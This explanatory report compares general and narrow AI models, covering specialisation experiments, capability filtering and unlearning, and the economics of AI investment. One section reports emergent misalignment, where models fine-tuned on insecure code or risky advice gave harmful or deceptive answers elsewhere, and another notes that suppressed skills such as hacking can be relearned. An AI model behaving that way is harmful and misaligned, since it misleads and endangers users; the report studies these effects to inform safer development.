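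Qi and colleagues tested whether a generalist would push specialists out of a system in which they competed. Their agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner paid its bid to the agent that acted before it and kept any reward its own step earned. The system removed agents that ran out of money and made modified copies of the richest. For a set of financial research questions, the researchers limited each specialist to one of four tools, then added a generalist with access to all four.

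The number of generalist agents rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to one. The specialists in searching company filings and those in searching the web each grew to between five and eight agents. Qi and colleagues explain that the specialists developed precise instructions for one kind of step, while the generalist's instructions became long and unfocused.

This result supports a division of labour, but all the agents ran on the same unchanged general model and differed only in their written instructions and the tools they could use. In a separate comparison, the system averaged 52.5% on the financial questions, while a single agent with every tool scored 45.0%. In mathematics, the system's best run scored 57.0%, above the single agent's 51.9%, but its average of 43.9% was lower. In chip design, the single agent had achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement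 over DOSA before the researchers introduced any competition.

### Data, precision and price

General models tend to do best on tasks that consist mostly of language and draw on several fields, such as civil law and interdisciplinary science. Their pretraining already covers much of the material. Narrow tools do best with large grids of measurements, protein sequences or medical scans, where the answer has a fixed form and ordinary text contains few examples.

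Laboratory images are an intermediate case. In tests by Han and colleagues, general models beat the science specialists but often misread the images. For the median model, about a third of errors, such as a wrong value from a spectrum, came from failing to see fine detail. A narrow tool that only reads spectra could reduce those errors and leave the reasoning to a general model. Han and colleagues did not give their models such a tool, so the size of the gain is unknown.

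Precision also matters in text, especially for sources. The specialised products had their clearest advantages in sourcing, both in the legal research test and in the physicians' ratings of OpenEvidence. Much of this advantage probably comes from curated databases, which a general developer could license. If so, the advantage would belong to whoever owns the database, and there would be little need for a narrow model.

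Price favours specialised models in coding, although the best choice depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose the coding index measured the percentage of tasks that each model completes. Claude Opus 4.7 would then complete four more tasks in every 100 than Composer 2.5, at an extra cost of $3.66 per task. It would be worth paying for if

cost of a failed task > $3.66 / 0.04 = $91.50.

Composer suits a programmer who can spot and fix a failure in a few minutes, but a bank whose payment system might stop working is better off with the stronger model. For the same reason, specialised models will probably take over routine work sooner than difficult work, even if everyone has access to both kinds.

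Specialisation can also raise costs. A smaller coding model saves money on each step, but some clinical systems wrap a general model in extra steps. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which such systems were modestly more accurate than the model alone, but used more than ten times as much text to reach an answer and, in some settings, took more than twice as long.

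### Test scores and investment

These tests compare existing systems, and general models have so far received far more money than most specialised ones. The scores don't show how good a legal or scientific model would be if a leading developer had spent a frontier budget on it, so investors can't use them to predict how either approach will develop.

A score in one field also doesn't measure a model's value in the rest of the market. A general model that comes second in law can still earn money from medicine, programming and office work, so its developer may attract more investment than the company that came first. A specialist doesn't always need the top score either. Amplifying reports that Cursor developed Composer partly to depend less on frontier developers and to control its own prices.

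The ranking may also change before an investment pays off. By November 2026, Han and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, successors to the models compared with Composer 2.5 in May.

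## Experiments on making general models narrower

Most of the specialised models in those comparisons were general models with extra training, so they kept many abilities outside their field. To make a narrow tool, a developer would have to leave those abilities out or remove them. Researchers have tried four ways of doing this.

| Method | Steps | Role of a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Training only on domain data | Start with random weights and train on one field | None |
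| Filtering data before training | Find the text on an unwanted subject, delete it and train on the rest | The result is a general model with a gap |
| Pruning or distilling | Delete parts of a general model and retrain what remains, or train a small network to copy its outputs in one field | Starting point or teacher |
| Removing knowledge afterwards | Train a finished model to do badly on one subject while keeping its other skills | Starting point |

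### Training on one domain

Mini-Enedina, the small model that only analyses how beams bend, is an example of the first method. Leitão Filho and colleagues trained it entirely on examples from validated physical simulations. Its outputs always had the right structure. However, producing the examples required software that could already solve these beam problems.

This method can fail when a skill depends on simpler skills that the domain's own data do not teach separately. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial case in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Each example contained 64 ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether four particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. In a hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those positions together. The network had to learn which positions counted.

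Of the 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone learned it in the same number of examples. This second group trained on five times as many examples of the hard task, because the first group's examples were split equally among the five tasks.

The hard task is difficult because a network that misses even one of the 16 positions does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has mastered the simple tasks can combine their four results instead of searching for all 16 positions at once.

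Michaud and colleagues call this task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. Their experiment shows that broad training can be necessary, but not how often it is. Law might be a real example, since interpreting a contract requires knowledge of ordinary language and everyday facts that contracts rarely include. A developer could try to teach those simpler skills without broad training, but would first have to identify them.

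### Leaving one subject out

The second method starts with the usual broad data and deletes part of it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to make models that knew little about potentially dangerous biology. They had a general model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. One version of the filter deleted all the flagged documents. Another used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones during the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

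The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted being taught the missing subject over 10,000 further training steps and 300 million tokens (words and word fragments). Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

Filtering out whole documents is crude because a model can learn from a few words in a text about something else. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore deleted individual words and phrases from the training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless test case, while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical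 text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The model trained without the deleted words and phrases did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Its biology scores fell slightly, and its scores in more distant subjects did not fall.

Filtering removes facts more reliably than it removes the ability to use them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models could find and use that answer. A filtered model with web search could therefore regain much of what its developer had left out.

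These experiments also left out one subject and kept all the others. A developer of a medical tool would need to do the opposite and decide how much biology, chemistry and ordinary language to keep. Depending on how much they kept, the result would range from a model trained on one domain to something close to a general model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried filtering on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

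*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore reduced the gain from extra training by about a sixth, from 57.2 to 47.7 percentage points. They also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and might make more difference on a harder test. The released model stayed within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark.

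This effect is much weaker than the one Rathi and Radford found for medicine, probably for two reasons. Moonshot started with a model that had already finished its original pretraining, so Kimi K3 still had whatever it had learned about security by then. Hacking also relies on skills that Moonshot wanted to keep, because a model that is good at understanding and fixing software has much of the knowledge needed to break it. Moonshot's comparison cannot show how much each reason contributed. The company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It was not trying to eliminate hacking ability entirely.

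A developer can therefore weaken one ability of a general model with little effect on the rest, but the model may rebuild a missing skill from related ones. For the same reason, a tool that did nothing except programming could still be good at hacking.

### Pruning and distilling

To prune a general model for one field, a developer estimates how much the model's error in that field would rise without each neuron (a small unit of the model), deletes the neurons that matter least and retrains the rest. To distil the model, the developer records the probability it gives each possible output and trains a smaller model, the student, to match those probabilities.

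Michaud and colleagues compared both methods with training from scratch. In one test, small networks had to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. For a given final network size, pruning a network that could read all ten digits took less data than either alternative. Only pruning consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 neurons in the network's inner layers.

They got a similar result with language models that predict Python code. They pruned Llama 3.2, a general model from Meta with about a billion weights, and retrained it on Python. For a given size and accuracy, this took much less data than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama. They call this result tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model. The comparison also leaves out the training that Llama needed before it could be pruned.

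The pruning experiments did not test whether the models had lost their other skills. The pruned models were smaller, but they may not have been much narrower.

### Why skills are hard to separate

Michaud and colleagues found that, after some retraining, deleting a model's neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python. A developer could delete a model's knowledge of history and keep its Python if each were stored in a separate group of neurons, but single neurons often respond to many unrelated inputs. One explanation is that a network needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature across many neurons and uses each neuron for many features.

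Researchers took small networks that had learned two separate families of odd-or-even tasks and deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping the networks' ability to do the first family. A little retraining often still restored some of their ability to do the second. Some networks separated the two families more cleanly than others, depending on their random starting weights.

Michaud and colleagues solved this problem in the small networks by training them further on the first family before pruning, with a penalty that pushed all of a neuron's weights toward zero unless the neuron was useful. They could then delete more neurons, and could no longer recover the second family. With Llama, the penalty made pruning less damaging but slightly reduced accuracy, and pruning followed by retraining was more efficient without the penalty.

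Models that send each input to only a few groups of weights, known as experts, may be easier to divide if different subjects use different experts. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, measured how much the experts chosen for one subject overlapped with those chosen for others, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. For medicine, Qwen3-235B scored 0.58 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31. Deleting every expert that handles law or programming would therefore damage medicine in both models, though probably more in DeepSeek-R1. The difference suggests that developers could design general models that are easier to split.

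### Removing knowledge afterwards

The last method, unlearning, trains a finished model to do badly on chosen material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to make small models forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. One technique left a model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. A short period of fine-tuning restored the forgotten skills.

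The researchers also took a model with two sets of skills and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had learned only the first set. The two models' answers became almost indistinguishable, but the model that had once had both sets relearned the second much faster than the other model learned it. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a tool's answers alone whether the tool lacks other abilities or its developer has only suppressed them.

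Distillation helped. When Lee and colleagues trained a student with random weights to copy the model after unlearning, the student acquired the skills they wanted and relearned the others slowly. To save computing power, they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the model:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise.

If α is 0, the copy is undamaged. As α rises toward 1, less of the old model remains, so the removal is harder to reverse but the copy takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60 to 80% as much computing power.

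A developer can also suppress a subject during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for models with about a billion weights. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

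| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression raised the amount about twentyfold, and its advantage grew with model size. It reduced performance somewhat in biology, the nearest subject, and less in others. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found much greater resistance, probably because they tested factual knowledge, which a model may learn long after it learns to predict the style of medical papers.

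### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a general model for one purpose can change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, studied whether fine-tuning a model in one field makes it behave badly in others, using eight models and 13 datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on questions outside the field of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no such effect. Models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ in which kinds they showed,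 so a developer who checked for only one kind could miss the others.

Adjusting how a model learns may not be enough to stop training on one subject from worsening its behaviour on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of each training step. No schedule clearly improved the model's other behaviour while teaching the advice equally well. They cite earlier evidence that a model learns a broad change in behaviour more easily than one limited to a single subject. They also fine-tuned on real chemistry answers from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers did the most harm, but even the highest-rated ones made behaviour on other subjects worse.

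Researchers still disagree about the cause. Domingues and colleagues' controls suggest that ordinary fine-tuning on good material is usually fairly safe, so these results are no reason to expect every legal or medical product to misbehave. But they do mean that developers have to test a fine-tuned model outside its field as well as inside it. AlphaFold doesn't have this problem because it can't answer unrelated questions.

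### What narrow tools inherit from general models

Developers can build some narrow tools without a general model. AlphaFold, GraphCast and many driving systems learn from large datasets about one kind of problem, and could keep improving even if work on general models stopped.

Tools that work mainly with language depend more on general models. A pruned model gets its weights from a general model, and a distilled model gets its training signal from one. Even filtering relied partly on general models. O'Brien and colleagues used one to list key terms, and Rathi and Radford used several to label medical text. People could do the listing and labeling at greater expense, but they could not so easily replace the general model that a distilled model learns from.

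Making narrow tools from general models does not require the general models to keep improving. Developers could stop training general models and spend years making narrow tools from existing ones, including those whose weights anyone can download. Further training within each field could make these tools better than their source at particular jobs. But a rival that kept improving its general model could distil a better set of tools from each new version. Narrow tools made this way therefore fit well with a future in which both kinds of AI coexist, but they give developers a reason to keep general models going and do not offer an independent way to replace them.

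Nobody in these experiments cut a leading general model down to one field, matched its original quality there, and showed that its other abilities were hard to restore. Michaud and colleagues explain why this might be impossible. If a general model is a collection of separate mechanisms for different tasks, a developer should be able to move the relevant ones into a smaller system. If its skill comes from a general method of reasoning, a legal tool of the same quality would need that method too, and could apply it to other subjects once someone supplied the facts.

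## Investment in general models and how much of it could be reused

A developer that switched to narrow tools would still own, or owe money for, everything it had bought to make general models. How much this would hold it back depends on which purchases it could reuse for narrow tools and whom it still had to pay.

### Spending and commitments

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own many of the data centres that train and run general models. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent more than $210 billion on property and equipment, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in all of 2026 and more in 2027. Some of this money has little to do with AI. For example, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to its cloud business.

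Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent 21% more on property and equipment that quarter than its businesses generated in cash, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, which more than covered the gap. Alphabet still reported a large profit because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years the company expects to use it. Amazon and Meta also spent more cash than they took in.

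These companies have promised to spend far more in future. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion, including more than $1 trillion from Alphabet and more than $800 billion from Meta, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). A little under half of Meta's total is for leases that have not started yet, which it will pay over as long as 30 years. By comparison, Nikkei earlier counted about $1.35 trillion of reported debt at five large US technology companies, according to Telecompaper's summary, *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*.

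Many of these promises are purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay later for servers, power or buildings. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) notes that they stay off a company's balance sheet until the supplier delivers, and that the big buyers count them differently. The totals are therefore only roughly comparable.

A commitment can also be hard to leave even when the contract is short. Meta agreed to pay about $12.3 billion to rent Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana, for four years from 2029. It can extend the lease to 20 years, but it has promised to cover the losses of the project's bondholders if it leaves sooner, according to 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese report of an analysis by The Wall Street Journal.

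### Spending ahead of income

Alphabet can pay for part of its investment with advertising income, but OpenAI has much less to fall back on. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company was still "far off from profitability", according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss for that quarter at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Its third-quarter costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, so its revenue would have to more than double to cover them, even if costs stopped growing.

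That loss is an adjusted figure that excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay and differs from OpenAI's cash burn, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). More encouragingly, the article reports that the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. However, these numbers imply that revenue grew by about $3.3 billion between the two quarters while costs grew by about $4.1 billion, and OpenAI cannot break even until its revenue grows by more dollars than its costs do.

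OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is about 31 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Investors who pay this price must expect much larger income later from a company whose main products are general models. If OpenAI announced that it would make only narrow tools, it would have to convince investors that those tools could earn as much. Otherwise it would raise less money while still losing billions of dollars a quarter.

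### Sunk costs and debts

Money that a company has spent and cannot get back is a sunk cost, and it gives the company no reason to continue a project. Suppose a developer has spent $10 billion on a data centre. It can now spend $3 billion on a general model that will earn $5 billion, or $1 billion on narrow tools that will earn $4 billion. The general model would earn $2 billion more than the new spending and the narrow tools $3 billion more, so the developer should make the narrow tools, however much the data centre cost.

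The data centre still affects the choice because the developer can use it. If the narrow tools needed a different building costing another $2 billion, they would add only $1 billion, and the general model would be the better choice. Past spending therefore favours general models only to the extent that the assets it bought are less useful for narrow tools than for general models.

Debt can change a developer's choice of product if the developer might be unable to pay, even though it owes the same amount whichever product it makes. Suppose narrow tools would certainly bring in $6 billion, while a general model has an even chance of bringing in $10 billion or nothing, an average of $5 billion. A developer without debts would choose the narrow tools.

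Now suppose it owes $5 billion. With narrow tools, its owners keep $1 billion. With the general model, they keep $5 billion half the time and nothing the other half, when the lenders bear the loss. That averages $2.5 billion, so the owners prefer the general model. In this example, they prefer it whenever the debt is above $2 billion.

Economists call this risk shifting. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or limiting what the borrower does. A company as profitable as Alphabet has little reason to gamble like this. The problem is more serious for a developer that loses money and has signed long contracts for computing power, because those contracts work much like debts. Investors' hopes and a company's debts can therefore keep it building general models even when its managers ignore sunk costs.

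### Which assets narrow tools could use

Some of the assets behind general models would suit narrow tools better than others. These ratings are rough judgements based on how the systems work.

| Asset | Usefulness for narrow tools | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Power connections and buildings | High | Few narrow tools need such large sites |
| Graphics processors | High | Small training runs would waste the costly networks that link thousands of chips |
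| Chips designed for language models | Varies | They suit only tools whose calculations resemble a language model's |
| Training data | High for law or programming, low for proteins or weather | Hospitals, laboratories and others hold much of the data that is missing |
| Staff skills | High for engineering | General developers may have few experts in any one field |
| Software libraries | High | Methods other than neural networks get less help from them |

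A power connection is useful to almost anyone who runs computers, and local voters' opposition to new data centres may make existing sites more valuable. Graphics processors, originally developed for video games, are also flexible and can do the arithmetic for a model of proteins as well as for a chatbot.

Chips that suit only language models are riskier. Most language models use a design called the transformer, and so does AlphaFold, as Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) note in *Should attention be all we need?* A chip built around transformers might therefore serve some narrow tools well, but it would be a poor fit for GraphCast, the weather system, which uses a different kind of network.

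Fishman and Hancox-Li also worry that general methods tempt developers to do without experts in the field where the model will be used. These experts help choose the data and notice wrong answers. A developer moving to medical tools could keep its engineers but would need more radiologists and access to scans that it could not collect from the web.

Most of the physical investment could be reused for narrow tools with little change to the equipment. It would be worth less to its owners if those tools needed less of it or if customers paid less for the results.

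### How quickly the hardware loses its value

Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. The table shows how $100 split the same way would lose value over time, assuming that the data centre lasts 20 years and that each asset loses the same amount of value every year.

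| Years after purchase | Servers and networking | Data centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $65 | $35 | $100 |
| 2 | $43 | $32 | $75 |
| 4 | $22 | $28 | $50 |
| 6 | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| 10 | $0 | $18 | $18 |

Half the value disappears in four years and three-quarters in six. If the company bought nothing more, its investment in computing equipment would fairly soon stop tying it to general models. The remaining assets would be mostly buildings and power equipment, which are the easiest to use for something else.

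These are accounting values, and the equipment may become obsolete sooner. If the amount of work new servers do per dollar doubles every two years, the same capacity costs a quarter of the original price after four years. But an old server can stay in use for longer than six years, as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

Companies are buying new assets much faster than their existing ones wear out. Alphabet's property and equipment depreciated by $8.4 billion in the third quarter, and the company spent six times as much on new assets. At the end of September, it also had $924 billion of purchase commitments, equal to more than four years of capital spending at the rate it planned for 2026. Some of these commitments are for energy and for goods it will sell. Its obligations stretch past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

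The amount of investment a restriction put at risk would therefore depend heavily on its timing. If a government barred companies from using their data centres for general models starting tomorrow, all $100 in the example would be at risk. If it announced the rule four years ahead and companies immediately stopped buying equipment for general models, only $50 would be left when the rule took effect. If companies did not believe the announcement, they would keep placing orders and it would save nothing.

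### Whether narrow tools could fill the data centres

Training the narrow tools that exist today would use only a small part of this capacity. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast in about four weeks on 32 of Google's own AI chips. With 100,000 such chips, a plausible number for training one leading general model, a company could train more than 3,000 systems the size of GraphCast at once, or about 40,000 in a year. That is more than the number of problems like weather forecasting that still need a solution.

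Narrow tools could become much larger if developers gave them the budgets that general models now get. Systems for driving or robotics, for instance, could learn from enormous amounts of video. But nobody knows how many fields would repay that spending, and a developer would need many of them to replace one general model.

Data centres also need chips to answer users' requests, and here the efficiency of narrow tools works against them. If a narrow tool does a tenth of the computation for each answer, people must ask for ten times as many answers to keep the same chips busy. Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, e. If the cost of an answer falls by a factor of k, the number of answers rises by a factor of k^e, and the demand for computing changes by a factor of k^(e − 1). For a tenfold fall in cost:

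| Elasticity (e) | Number of answers | Demand for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Narrow tools would fill the data centres only if cheaper answers increased use more than proportionally. That could happen in a field such as drug discovery, where a laboratory can test millions of candidate molecules by computer. It is less likely in radiology, where the number of patients limits the number of scans.

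Owners also need enough revenue to cover depreciation. At the third quarter's rate, Alphabet's assets depreciate by about $33 billion a year. Covering that would take all the revenue of more than 80 companies the size of Harvey, a legal AI company and one of the more successful specialised companies. The comparison is imperfect, because Alphabet's assets also run its search engine and YouTube.

If a shift to narrow tools left chips idle, the owners could rent them out cheaply to scientists, film studios and ordinary businesses. Low enough prices would probably bring most of the chips back into use, but the owners would earn much less than they had counted on when they borrowed. They could therefore take large losses even if almost all the equipment were reusable. If general models continued alongside narrow tools, most of these losses would be avoided, because general models would use the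 capacity that narrow tools did not need.

### Research topics

Companies and universities have also invested years of research in the methods behind today's AI. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) measured whether this had reduced the variety of topics researchers study. They collected AI papers from a public archive of 1.84 million scientific articles running to August 2020. A program sorted the language of the abstracts into 750 topics, and the researchers removed 193 that were too common or too hard to interpret.

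They then measured diversity in three ways. Two of the measures account for how evenly the papers are spread across topics. Both rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017, although the number of papers kept growing fast. The third ignores how many papers each topic has and measures only how different the topics are from one another. It rose earlier and more smoothly. The evidence that diversity stopped increasing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it declined.

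Papers with authors from companies covered a less diverse set of topics than other papers on all three measures. When Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each one published, companies were usually still less diverse, but the difference was often statistically weak. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. Corporate money is therefore unlikely to fully explain the narrow range of topics, unless it also shapes research at those universities.

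Companies concentrated on online advertising, recommendations, the use of graphics processors and similar subjects, while universities did relatively more work on medical scans and health care. Medical imaging is one of the fields where narrow tools have done best. If researchers move from universities to companies that make general models, such fields could lose some of the people who know them well.

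These data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they describe how the field developed but not how concentrated it is in 2026. They also exclude work that companies chose not to publish. Ideally, a current measurement would count the staff and computing power behind each line of research, since one training run can now cost more than producing thousands of papers.

Klinger and colleagues draw on economic models of why research might concentrate too much on popular methods. A scientist who keeps working on an unpopular method benefits everyone by preserving an alternative in case the popular one runs into problems. But the scientist receives little of that benefit and gives up the quicker rewards of working on the popular method.

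### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, *Making Intelligence*, 2023). Researchers had many of the main ideas of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, by the 1980s. But they could not apply those ideas on a large scale until the 2010s, when graphics processors had become powerful enough. The early successes attracted money for more data and better hardware, which led to further successes.

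Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that it is now extremely hard to switch from neural networks to another approach. Programmers have put enormous amounts of time into PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software libraries that many researchers use to build these networks. Researchers have also learned from experience how to make the networks work, and they can draw on a huge number of published results. Someone who wanted to classify images with a different statistical method would have to do without most of this help. If the attempt failed, nobody could tell whether the method was worse or researchers had just put less work into it.

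Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give an example in which extra work changed how two approaches compared. Transformers had overtaken an older kind of neural network at recognising images, but the older networks became competitive again after researchers added some of the engineering improvements from transformers. The pair add that benchmarks can hide the effect of such work. When funders invest in whatever scores best today, the other approaches fall further behind in the next round of tests.

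This helps explain why neural networks beat other kinds of AI, but it explains much less about why general models beat narrow tools. AlphaFold and GraphCast are neural networks too, and they benefited from the same advantages as ChatGPT. Their developers use similar chips and software and many of the same skills. The switching cost that Fishman and Hancox-Li describe would be a bigger obstacle for proposals that move away from neural networks, such as the explicit maps of medical facts that Belova and colleagues want to build.

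### Google DeepMind's argument from investment

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main way to make AI more capable. It argues that past investment gives the paradigm a "first mover advantage" in capital and expertise, and that companies have little incentive to fund alternatives while the paradigm keeps delivering progress. Alternatives are riskier and take longer to pay off, and switching to one could strand assets that companies have already bought.

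Shah and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this. If each generation of models needs far more computing power, costs will rise and cheaper alternatives will become more attractive. They cite an estimate that the cost of training frontier systems grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply the cost by about 80. They still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment, but they call their argument "not decisive" because scientific paradigms have often changed.

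Their prediction is easy to mistake for one about general models. They define the current paradigm as the use of growing amounts of computation and data for learning and search, and one of their examples is the kind of system that mastered Go. By that definition, Google DeepMind could move all its chips and staff to systems like AlphaGo and AlphaFold without leaving the paradigm. (Elsewhere in the paper they do observe a trend toward more general systems, but they support it separately.)

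Their reasons are also much weaker when the alternative is a narrow tool that uses neural networks. Such tools already work in several fields, so they are less risky than an untested kind of AI, and they can use most of the same equipment. The remaining financial obstacle is that companies have borrowed and raised money by promising to sell one model to almost every industry, and narrow tools would have to earn enough to satisfy those lenders and investors.

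## Use of general models and the cost of switching away

Investors and lenders are counting on general models to win many more customers. Those customers could make general models harder to displace if each new user makes the models more attractive to the next. Arthur's theory of lock-in depends on this effect. Without it, even a billion users could leave general models for something slightly better or cheaper.

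The gain could come from data from users, revenue that pays for more training, software that developers build around a model, workers' habits, or models that help build their successors.

### Revenue and data from users

More customers bring in more money, which buys computing power for better models, which attract more customers. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026.

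Increasing returns would make combined revenue growth accelerate, but so would a faster-growing company becoming a larger share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of their combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

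Revenue also pays for only part of the training. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about twice its revenue, and investors covered the difference. There is strong evidence that wider use brings in money, but weaker evidence that this money keeps general models ahead. Narrow tools earn revenue too, although each has a smaller market.

*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that generative AI products improve with data from their users the way search engines do. When people click the third search result instead of the first, the search engine's owner learns which page was more useful. Conversations with a chatbot are more complicated than clicks, so it is harder to build a system that improves from them automatically. Training on text that earlier models wrote can even make a model worse. Most people also use these tools alone and gain little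 when others join, unlike members of a social network.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, yet by autumn 2024 many rival models had matched or passed GPT-4 on a broad test of knowledge. The evidence that developers gained from user data was therefore weak, at least until mid-2025. Asoni and colleagues warn that the gain could grow as companies fine-tune models on their own data. This seems most likely in coding, where a program's tests show whether an answer worked. But such data would help a narrow coding tool as much as a general model.

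### Software and working habits

A company that builds a product on a general model writes instructions for the model, connects it to other software and tests the results. Asoni and colleagues counted roughly 1,600 companies making AI applications and about 85 making foundation models. Some of the applications may use narrow models, so the count is a rough guide to how much companies have built on general ones.

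Harvey's experience suggests that this software does little to tie a company to one supplier. It could tie companies more firmly to general models than to any supplier, because a product that accepts any written request needs a model that can handle any request. A company whose product only sorts invoices could switch to a narrow tool fairly easily.

The evidence on habits is strongest for programmers. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. The study required developers to do some of their work without AI, and a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to do so. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with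 signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

Workers may also lose the skills they would need to go back. Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its own staff raised concerns about how people would keep up their technical expertise. One employee later said they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

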